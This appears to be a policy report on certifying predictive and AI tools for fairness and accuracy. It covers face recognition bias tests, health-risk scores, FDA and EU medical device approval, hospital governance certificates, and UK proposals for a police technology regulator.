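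The score was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

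Spending differed from need because Black patients had less access to care. Across the whole sample, they had 58% more active illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Cost looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, and an examiner who checked only how well the score predicted costs could have approved it. But a score that predicted costs more accurately would have reproduced the shortfall in care more closely.

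Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then changed only what the algorithm was trained to predict, choosing a mixture of health and cost. HealthExec reports that this cut the bias by 84%. The researchers could find the problem only because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the scores, and a certifier would need the same data.

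*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A certifier should answer this question before calculating any error rates. For a pretrial score, the certifier should determine whether a new arrest is a good enough proxy for a new crime. That is harder to answer, because no laboratory result can reveal a crime that the police never recorded.

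### Face recognition and the match threshold

British police can compare a picture from a street or doorbell camera with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software, which is made by Cognitec, and the Home Office published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in December 2025. Testers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, then searched for them among some 180,000 real custody images.

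When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That result is of little use for judging the risk to innocent people, because a search with no minimum similarity score returns candidates even if the person isn't in the database. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out, and counted how often anyone scored above a threshold.

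| Volunteers | False matches at 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one for a white woman. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. The higher threshold replaced a disparity in false matches with one in missed matches, which is still an improvement for innocent people because a missed match mainly hurts the victim and the investigators.

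According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and ordered a higher threshold for matches. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. How much was lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct, which these figures don't show.

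The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold now in use. The Home Office says that at this setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the racial gaps were wide. The real database also holds roughly 100 times as many photographs as the test database, which gives the software far more chances to find a lookalike.

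The Home Office's main defence is that trained staff check every candidate and look for other evidence before acting. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But the laboratory tested only the software, so its results do not show whether human checking removes the bias. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier.

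The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of the new software on the same volunteers. The software made no mistakes for any group within a range of thresholds, but gaps between groups reappeared above that range. At a setting where it found 95% of people overall, it found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of white volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

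The software made no false matches among the Black women who volunteered, but there were only 60 of them. By the rule for clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage. The new software is probably much fairer than the old, but the police would need tests on real search images to know how much fairer.

In the United States, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* publishes a table of how each face recognition product's errors vary by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025. It covers one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller against a passport, but not the database searches that police run. NIST still describes the summary measures as drafts and warns that missed matches depend strongly on photograph quality. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in NIST's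 separate test of database searches, but an overall ranking does not show police which groups the remaining errors affect.

### How many people a fairness test needs

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The significance criterion is weak for certification. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software produced false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white women, but the laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small to be statistically significant. With so few volunteers, even a serious gap could fail to reach significance, so a maker could pass by testing fewer people. A certifier should therefore demand evidence that the gap is small.

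Proving that a system is fair takes a lot of data. By the usual formula, measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 139 people with the disease, and a fairness test needs that many in each group. If 2% of a group have the disease, the tester must screen 6,950 of its members to find 139 cases. If the group makes up 5% of the population and the tester screens everyone who comes, the total is 139,000 people, more than the roughly 106,000 enrolled in the MASAI trial of breast screening.

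Even 139 cases may be too few for a decision. If the certifier wants proof, with the same margin of error, that sensitivity in the small group is no more than five points below everyone else's, a perfectly fair tool would pass only about half the time. It would pass only if, by chance, its measured sensitivity in the small group was at least as high as everyone else's. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many cases.

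Testers can reduce the burden by recruiting more heavily from small groups or by pooling known cases from several hospitals. They should also name the groups before testing. A maker who chooses them afterwards can leave out a group for which the system performs poorly. Even in a system with no gaps, someone who makes 40 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level will find two on average. For some combinations, such as Black women over 70 with a rare cancer, no certifier will find enough cases, and the certificate should state that the system's performance for them is unknown.

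### Limits, reports and reasons

The simplest rule sets a maximum gap between groups' error rates. It is easy to enforce, but the result can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. At a threshold of 0.8, the Cognitec software's false match rates for Black and white women differed by less than ten percentage points, so the software would pass a ten-point limit. It would fail any sensible limit on the ratio of the two rates, but that ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women appears to be based on a single false match.

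A maker can also meet a gap limit by making the tool worse for the group it serves best. A ceiling on the error rate in every group avoids both problems. For example, the certifier might require that no group's false match rate exceed 1%. This works well for face recognition, where good software can achieve very low rates for everyone. It would not work for pretrial scores, because a ceiling low enough to protect defendants would probably rule out every existing tool.

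A duty to report fairness results would leave buyers to judge whether a system is fair. Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard where companies would publish yearly assessments using several fairness measures. It would also show whether the company held a certificate from a standards body and whether outsiders had audited the figures. India has gone further towards a formal scheme. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a 2023 standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre for assessing AI systems for fairness, rating them and certifying them.

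Publication would have made a difference in the British case, where more than a year passed between the warning to police chiefs and the public report. But people in a custody database can't respond to a bad rating by choosing another product, so reporting protects them only if someone with authority over the police acts on the figures.

A justified-choice rule would require the applicant to state which measure it had equalised, what it had given up to do so, and which alternatives it had tried. This rule fits the mathematics best, because no tool can do well on every measure when base rates differ. But a company could test its product on every measure and then write a justification for whichever one it passed, as Northpointe could easily have done with predictive value.

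The public authority that buys or regulates a tool could prevent this by choosing the measure before testing begins. It is a political question whether a court should worry more about wrongly flagged defendants or future victims, and neither a vendor nor a certifier has any special right to answer it. The certifier would then check whether the tool meets the chosen limit and publish its results on the other measures, so that people could see what the choice sacrificed.

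Shabani and Rahimzadeh (2025), in *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review*, argue that regulators do not explicitly consider fairness when they weigh the evidence for a medical device. Research ethics boards and the committees that control access to patient data may have considered fairness earlier, but their reviews rarely reach the regulator. The paper outlines three ways to add a fairness check to the existing process, called the airport, fast-track and labelling models.

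They emphasize whether the training data are representative and fairly collected. That would help with a skin-cancer detector trained almost entirely on pale skin. A review of the data alone would have missed the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because the algorithm would have learned to predict spending even from a perfectly representative set of bills. A checkpoint in device review should therefore cover the prediction target and the results for each group as well as the data.

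### The law on using race

A developer can use race to calculate the score, to set different thresholds for different groups, or only to check the results. Discrimination law restricts the first two most. The most direct way to equalise COMPAS's false positive rates is to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, but a county that did so would have great difficulty defending it, because American courts apply their strictest scrutiny when the government classifies people by race.

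Medicine has used race more freely, but specialist societies have been removing it from clinical formulas, as *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes. An American Thoracic Society panel did so for lung tests in 2023 because doctors were failing to diagnose lung disease in Black patients. But removing race from an algorithm's inputs does not make it fair. A score based on spending disadvantages Black patients whether or not race is an input.

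A certifier can't check whether a system's results are fair without knowing which group each person belongs to. European data protection law restricts the processing of ethnic data, although the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use it, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. A company without such data can't show that its system is fair, and it may benefit from not knowing. One way around this is to use volunteers, as in the British face tests, where participants stated their own ethnicity and agreed to further use of their images in police testing. This is practical for photographs, but testing predictions of sepsis or reoffending requires data on real patients and defendants, so the certifier would have to work with hospital or court records under legal safeguards.

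### Fair tools and unfair policies

Some critics argue that certifying the tool examines the wrong thing, because the harm comes from what people do with it. Chouldechova's analysis supports them. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flags. Among people who would not have been arrested again, the average Black defendant would serve about 2.6 months more than the average white one, which is 12 months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag instead brings a place in a support programme, the people who lose out are those who needed help but were not flagged, and COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones. The same software, with the same error rates, can therefore leave either group worse off depending on the policy.

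Fairness also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally for men and women of each ethnic group, 37% of these candidates would be Black women. If searches instead followed the pattern of arrests, 9% would be Black women and 27% would be Asian men, although Asian men account for only about 7% of the arrests used in the calculation. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias.

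Friedman and colleagues considered certifying each use separately, which would answer part of this objection if the certificate lapsed whenever the policy changed. Other harms would not show up in any test of the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face matches by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

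## Who certifies in medicine

A hospital that wants evidence of an AI system's sensitivity, error rates by group and performance on live cases will look for an institution that has already checked them. Several American and European institutions approve medical AI in some form, but hardly any of them run the software. The FDA and Europe's notified bodies mostly read evidence the maker has produced. The newest private schemes assess how a company or hospital manages AI, so a hospital can hold their certificate while using a model that no outsider has examined.

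### The FDA's three routes

Most makers of AI devices use the *510(k)* route, named after a section of American device law. The maker names a *predicate*, a similar device already on the market, and shows that the new product has the same intended use and is about as safe and effective. The FDA then *clears* the new product. A maker with no predicate can apply through *De Novo* if the risk is low or moderate. The maker must show that the product is safe and effective using evidence from the product itself, and the FDA sets requirements that later products of the same kind must meet. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, which normally involves clinical trials.

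Only about 4% of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, or roughly 60, came through the two harder routes.

The eye-screening program IDx-DR shows what evidence the FDA can require under De Novo. The program examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Before authorising it in 2018, the FDA considered a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the program correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others. Makers of similar programs could then name IDx-DR as their predicate.

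A later product inherits its predicate's standing and may also inherit its weak evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps can pass down a chain of predicates, many of which never had rigorous clinical validation. Small losses in performance could also add up. Suppose the first scan reader detects 90% of bleeds, and the FDA accepts a successor that does up to two percentage points worse. If each new product uses the one before it as its predicate and takes the full allowance, the fifth successor detects only 80%, even though each decision looked reasonable. The FDA has no such fixed allowance and can ask for more data, so this weakness is possible but has not been measured. A fixed minimum sensitivity for each type of device would remove it.

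The FDA's public records show that many devices reached the market with little clinical evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for half of the devices and explicit statements that no such study had been done for another quarter. Most of the studies used old records, and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex and only a quarter by age group, so a hospital usually couldn't check whether a device worked equally well for men and women or across age groups.

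A maker without a clinical study may still have done technical tests, and not every product needs a randomised trial. Even so, very few devices, three of 1,357, were tested on patient outcomes.

### What recalls suggest about missing studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by late 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and the most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements. Recalls were more frequent among devices that had reached the market without clinical validation and among those from publicly traded companies.

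The FDA uses the word "recall" even when the maker fixes the software and the hospital keeps using it, so a recall is often less serious than it sounds. The number of recalls also depends on how likely someone is to notice and report faults. A publicly traded company with thousands of customers will hear about more problems than a small firm with ten, and a device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. The link between recalls and missing validation could therefore be partly an effect of company size or sales.

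A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. It found few formal withdrawals from the market. Both studies use the FDA's recall records, so the second confirms the first less strongly than a study of separate data would. The result is still useful to a certifier, who can see when the maker applies that a clinical study is missing. The certifier could then require external validation, or grant a certificate that expires unless the maker supplies results from the first year.

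### The attempt to approve companies

Software companies dislike waiting for a review of every product. In 2017 the FDA started a pilot called Pre-Cert. It planned to appraise each company first, then review that company's lower-risk products lightly or not at all. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Pear Therapeutics, which made prescription apps for addiction and insomnia. The appraisal was to cover patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether the company looked for problems before customers reported them.

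The FDA ended the pilot in 2022. It had no legal power to waive product review for companies that did well, and too few products came through the pilot for a proper comparison with the ordinary method. So the agency never learned whether companies with good habits reliably make safe software.

Epic's first sepsis model is a reason to doubt the idea of certifying companies rather than individual products. The model's problems came from how Epic had defined sepsis and dated its onset, and an inspector of the company's general engineering standards could easily have missed them. A company can also change long before its certificate is updated. Pear went bankrupt in April 2023 and other firms bought its apps, so an approval of Pear's culture would soon have meant nothing to the patients who used them.

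### Notified bodies in Europe

Most of the EU's notified bodies are private companies that manufacturers choose and pay. This arrangement came under scrutiny after one of these companies certified the maker of the fraudulent PIP breast implants. For a medical device, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reads the technical file, which contains the test results and clinical evidence. Its certificate lasts up to five years.

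In the medium-risk classes, which include much diagnostic software, European law lets the notified body review the files for only a sample of a maker's devices. A hospital may therefore buy certified software for reading scans whose file no outsider has read. Sampling makes sense for a company that sells forty sizes of the same catheter, but it is less reassuring for one that sells forty algorithms, because a good result for the algorithm that finds fractures is hardly evidence about the one that finds tumours.

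European device law doesn't specify how makers should study AI devices either, according to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*. According to the same review, makers train most of these devices on data from one institution or population and validate them mainly on similar data. One notified body could accept a test on archived data from a single hospital while another demanded results from several. Outsiders would struggle to notice the difference, because the assessment reports are normally confidential. The FDA at least publishes summaries of its decisions, so researchers could count how many American devices lacked a clinical study.

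Pennic (2026), in *Scarlet Raises $50M to Build AI-Native Medical Device Certification*, reports that Scarlet is the only one of about 52 notified bodies designated under EU device law to work exclusively on software and AI. Two former engineers from the health company Babylon founded it in 2021. Scarlet also certifies medical software in Britain and reviews some 510(k) applications for the FDA, which still makes the final decision. A maker can therefore have Scarlet review one product for all three markets.

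Scarlet competes on speed. Older bodies typically take 12 to 18 months to issue a first certificate and another six to eight to approve a minor update, according to Pennic, whose article largely follows the company's account. A model can be out of date before such a review ends, and a slow review protects nobody if the reviewers don't understand machine learning. But Scarlet's investors have just put in $50 million and will want it to win customers, who prefer quick approval. Buyers can't yet tell whether its reviews are faster because the reviewers know more or because they ask for less evidence.

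### The laboratories that were to test the models

In the United States, private certification began as a proposal for the industry to govern itself. In *Enhancing Trust in AI Through Industry Self-Governance* (2021), Joachim Roski and colleagues argued that overblown claims were eroding users' trust in medical AI. They wanted developers, hospitals and others to agree on standards and have an outside body verify compliance through certification or accreditation. Government could encourage the scheme, which would supplement the law. The proposal did not specify who would do the testing or on whose patients.

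In January 2024, Nigam Shah of Stanford University and eight co-authors proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* a nationwide network of health AI assurance laboratories, supported jointly by government and private organisations. A developer would submit a model to a laboratory, which would test it on patient data outside the developer's control and report how it performed in different populations. Hospitals would share the reports and use them to keep checking the model after purchase. No other American scheme came as close to providing external validation before hospitals bought a model.

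The co-authors included the FDA's head of digital health, the National Coordinator for Health IT, and Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). CHAI is a non-profit founded by clinicians, and its members include large hospital systems and technology companies. It set out to write the standards for the laboratories.

Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that the government would be handing its work to organisations with a stake in the outcome. A laboratory run by a coalition member might have to judge a start-up's product that competed with the member's own. Health officials in the Trump administration later distanced themselves from CHAI for similar reasons, fearing that large incumbents would use it to keep small companies out. The conflict of interest was real, since the Mayo Clinic, one of the coalition's founders, has a business that works with AI developers.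 But large hospitals also hold the varied patient records that a laboratory needs. The objection is mainly about who would own the laboratories, and a public body could have tested models on the same records.

Local variation is a more awkward problem for the plan. Epic's rebuilt sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. A central laboratory could not have given each hospital the right threshold, but it could have warned them that no single threshold would suit them all, and it could have rejected models that did badly everywhere.

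The federal government never set up the network. The coalition's most visible work since then has been guidance for hospitals.

### Certificates for hospitals and companies

The Joint Commission, a non-profit, accredits most American hospitals, which in health care means approving the organisation. In June 2025 it announced that it would work with CHAI on guidance and a new certification programme (Joint Commission, 2025). The guidance followed in September. In 2026 CHAI published a set of playbooks, and days later the Joint Commission launched its *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* certificate. The Joint Commission had first brought together more than 20 groups from healthcare and technology, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

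The certificate is voluntary, and its standards cover five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not validate or certify individual products. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the programme also does not judge whether a particular use of AI is appropriate.

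Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The Joint Commission had looked at areas such as AI oversight, patient data protection, staff training, and processes for finding bias and monitoring tools. The announcement gives no error rates for the tools. It describes the certificate as recognition of "responsible, safe, and ethical adoption", which a patient could easily take to mean that somebody had tested the algorithms.

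Still, a hospital that checks its own alerts will notice if too many of them are false, which the FDA can't discover by reviewing a file. The certificate would be far more useful if each hospital had to submit the sensitivity and positive predictive value of its main tools, measured on its own patients. An inspector could then see whether the monitoring process had ever produced any results, and whether anyone had acted on them.

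URAC, a smaller accreditor, examines companies that develop AI as well as organisations that use it. It launched its Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditation in 2025 and made its first three awards in August 2026. According to Pennic's *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (2026), they went to:

- Guidehealth, which provides software and services for managing the health of large groups of patients
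- RediMinds, an AI consultancy that also handles payment disputes
- SandsRx, which runs a specialty pharmacy

None of them received it for software that reads scans or diagnoses disease. URAC's criteria concern how an organisation manages risk, monitors its tools and discloses what they do. Pennic reports that the review prompted RediMinds to write a policy on staff use of unapproved AI tools and to restrict what staff may type into public language models. These changes are worthwhile and probably protect patients' privacy, but they are not evidence that RediMinds' software gives correct answers.

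These schemes resemble Pre-Cert, with a private body in the FDA's place. Unlike Pre-Cert, which would have let an approved company skip some product review, a Joint Commission or URAC certificate does not exempt anyone from the FDA's rules. The danger is that buyers and patients will treat the certificate as a substitute for FDA review. This danger is greatest for the many decision-support tools that the FDA does not review, where a governance certificate may be the only certificate they see.

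### What the October 2026 rule removed

Many of those tools come inside hospital records software, for which the United States has a separate federal certificate. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) sets the criteria, and private certification bodies it has authorised examine the software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

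From January 2025 the criteria covered predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. The developer had to give users 31 facts about each tool it supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known limits, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it, its performance and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Certification required no minimum accuracy, so a poor model could pass with a complete label. But a hospital that read the label could at least learn whether the developer had tested the model elsewhere.

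ONC finalised a rule on 26 October 2026 that removes both requirements. The rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants the programme to focus on software connections that let different systems exchange health data.

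ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters on the proposal opposed dropping the labels, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital committees that buy and supervise software. Their argument is stronger. Similarly, few nurses read the technical file for an infusion pump, but hospitals still want someone to read it before they buy the pump.

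The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) explains that this total assumes savings of about $108 million a year, continued forever and discounted at 7%. The estimate covers the whole rule, so the saving from AI labels alone is smaller.

The protections ONC pointed to leave a gap. The FDA has chosen not to review many decision-support tools. According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, the discrimination rule applies to all kinds of tools that aid clinical decisions, from flowcharts to AI. But it binds hospitals and other providers, not the companies that sell them software. A hospital must therefore avoid using a biased model, but it has just lost its federal right to see whether the vendor tested the model for bias.

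Hospitals can restore that right in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts into purchase agreements, ask for them again with every update, and monitor the tools themselves. A large university hospital can manage this, but a rural hospital with one person in charge of all its computers has little bargaining power over a national vendor and nobody to analyse the results.

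Hospitals already did this work unevenly before the labels existed. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had checked their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have done these checks.

Medicare's experience as a buyer suggests that checking is worthwhile. In a six-state pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit show that within three months Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians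 reviewed the rest. Nonalgorithmic treats this as clinicians reversing the AI in more than half of the cases they reviewed. That may be too harsh, because the pilot requires a clinician to review a request before anyone refuses it, so software that refers doubtful cases to clinicians is working as intended. But the compliance demands are clear evidence of faults, which Medicare found only because it checked.

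### What each approval shows

| Approval | What the examiner looks at | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance | A product, from the maker's evidence | The product is about as safe and effective as an earlier one | That the earlier product had good evidence, or that patients do better |
| FDA De Novo or premarket approval | A product, from the maker's evidence | The product is safe and effective enough for its intended use | How well it works at a particular hospital |
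| EU notified body's certificate | The maker's quality system and technical files, sometimes only a sample | The maker follows device law, and the files examined support its claims | That an outsider has read the file for every product |
| Joint Commission certificate | A hospital's or health system's governance | The organisation has people and procedures for supervising AI | That any of its AI tools is accurate or fair |
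| URAC accreditation | The governance of a company or other organisation | It has procedures for managing AI risks | That its products work |
| Federal health IT certificate, from 28 December 2026 | The functions of records software | The software meets the remaining criteria, such as those for security and data exchange | Anything about how well its predictive tools work |

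## Who certifies in criminal justice

Police and courts in Britain and the United States can start using an AI tool that no outside body has approved. From December 2027, European law will require an assessment, but in most cases the provider will do it. Britain has come closest to creating a certifier. A House of Lords committee proposed one in 2022, the government rejected the idea, and ministers now promise a watchdog with some of the powers the committee wanted. The United States runs large public tests of face recognition, but police can buy a product that did badly in them or was never tested.

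### The Lords proposal and the government's reply

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Technology rules?* (2022) followed a ten-month inquiry into the use of algorithms in the justice system of England and Wales. According to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), the committee heard that sellers often made untested claims about their products and that most public bodies lacked the expertise and resources to evaluate them. More than 30 public bodies, programmes and initiatives had some part in governing the technology, and the committee could not work out who was responsible for what.

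The committee recommended a single national body, which AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system* (2022) describes as independent, set up by statute and with its own budget. The body would write scientific standards, evaluate each tool against them and certify those that passed. Police forces could choose freely among certified tools but could not introduce uncertified ones. The committee called the certified tools "kitemarked", after the quality mark that BSI licenses for products such as smoke alarms.

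After a transition period, the rule would also have applied to tools already in use, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*. Scherer's grandfather clause would have exempted most of those tools. The difference is large in policing, because British forces have had a national system for searching custody photographs since 2014, and a rule for new purchases alone would not have covered it.

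The committee also wanted a fresh impact assessment each time a force used a tool in a new context or for a new purpose. The certificate would have covered whether the tool worked, while the assessment would have covered whether a particular use was acceptable. Under such a rule, Baltimore's police would have had to publish their reasons before extending a street-camera programme to aircraft.

Ministers rejected the plan in June 2022. Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* quotes their view that certification can "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly". The policing minister, Kit Malthouse, had already told the committee that the courts should test these technologies, because new legislation would stifle innovation. In a November debate recorded in Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), Home Office minister Lord Sharpe of Epsom added that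 bad actors might game a certificate and that police might hide behind one. He argued that whether a use is necessary and proportionate depends on the facts of each case, so the responsibility should stay with the police.

Lord Sharpe was right that a certificate can't settle whether a police force should scan a particular crowd, but the committee had not proposed using one for that. The force would still have to decide, just as a hospital remains responsible for its patients after it buys an authorised scan reader. Vendors may game a test they know in advance, though a certifier can reduce that danger by keeping the test images secret. The argument from cost is weaker. Leaving evaluation to the 43 police forces in England and Wales is cheap only if they don't do it, because if each one evaluated its tools properly, the public would pay for much of the same work 43 times.

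The law reform charity JUSTICE later returned to the idea of a central body in *AI in policing*, which recommends that the body set mandatory technical standards through statutory codes, include a citizens' panel, and help police forces test tools against the standards. This would deal with the shortage of expertise but do less about the conflict of interest, because a force that has already chosen a product wants it to pass. The central body could reduce the conflict by running the tests itself, or at least by publishing the results whether or not the force liked them.

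### The framework of November 2026

By the end of 2025 the government had accepted that it needed new legislation for face recognition, partly because it wanted police to use the technology more. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), ministers concluded that existing law did not give police enough confidence to use it "at significantly greater scale" and did not consistently reassure the public. They proposed a single oversight body, which would probably take over the work of the Forensic Science Regulator and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

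The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It listed twelve powers the body might have, but certifying products was not among them. The listed powers included publishing codes of practice, investigating misuse, issuing compliance notices, asking a court to stop a force from using a technology, and setting standards to help assure scientific validity.

Several respondents wanted certification included in the new legal framework. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) proposed making it an offence to carry out a regulated activity without meeting the legal conditions. A high-risk activity would need two approvals, permission from the regulator for the activity and a certificate for the technology. They wanted the law to define activities rather than list technologies, so that it would cover software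 that tracked a suspect's jacket through hours of CCTV, even if the software never analysed a face.

Oswald and colleagues based their case for certification partly on interviews with police officers. They found a "worrying susceptibility" to vendors who repackage basic tools, such as a general-purpose language model, as bespoke policing products without disclosing how they work. An officer watching a sales demonstration could easily miss the repackaging. A certifier could require the vendor to name the underlying model before testing, and could refuse to examine the product otherwise.

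In *Home Office Consultation*, William Webster, the current commissioner for England and Wales, wanted the duties to increase with risk. Users of a low-risk technology would follow a code and accept audits. Users of a medium-risk one would also have to notify the regulator of the evidence that it was scientifically valid. For a high-risk one, the regulator would have to make sure that the technology was properly evaluated before and during use. He suggested that the regulator might "possibly certify" high-risk applications.

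Webster also warned that proper evaluation is slow and expensive, so police may accept the supplier's own tests instead. He proposed that the regulator license independent organisations to do the testing if it could not afford to do it itself. In his own office, a large backlog built up while the commissioner's post was vacant, because by law only the commissioner can decide certain police applications to keep people's biometric data. A certifier that depended on one official could also leave police waiting for months, or give ministers a reason to let them go ahead without a certificate.

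#### What the government promised

The government replied on 4 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the government had received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, and plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent body with powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards". The rules would cover the police and other public bodies, and a separate code would cover businesses such as shops.

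According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the watchdog will advise on standards and make recommendations to ministers. In extreme cases it can seek an injunction to stop a force using a technology. The government will write the code of practice, in consultation with the watchdog. Any technology that law enforcement uses must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race.

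On this description, the new body would supervise how police use a product but would not certify it beforehand. The testing requirement comes closest to certification, but the government has not announced who would run the tests, what result would count as a pass, or whether police could still use a product that failed. If the code of practice set strict rules on those three points, Britain would in effect have compulsory certification for police biometrics.

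Existing practice gives reason to doubt that a duty to test will be enough. The Home Office already requires independent bias tests of any face recognition algorithm it funds for the police. In December 2025 it published the National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec software, which showed wide racial gaps. Eleven months later, the Home Office was still saying that forces could introduce the replacement "from next year". The test produced good evidence and helped to justify a better product, but no rule required the old one to be withdrawn after a bad result.

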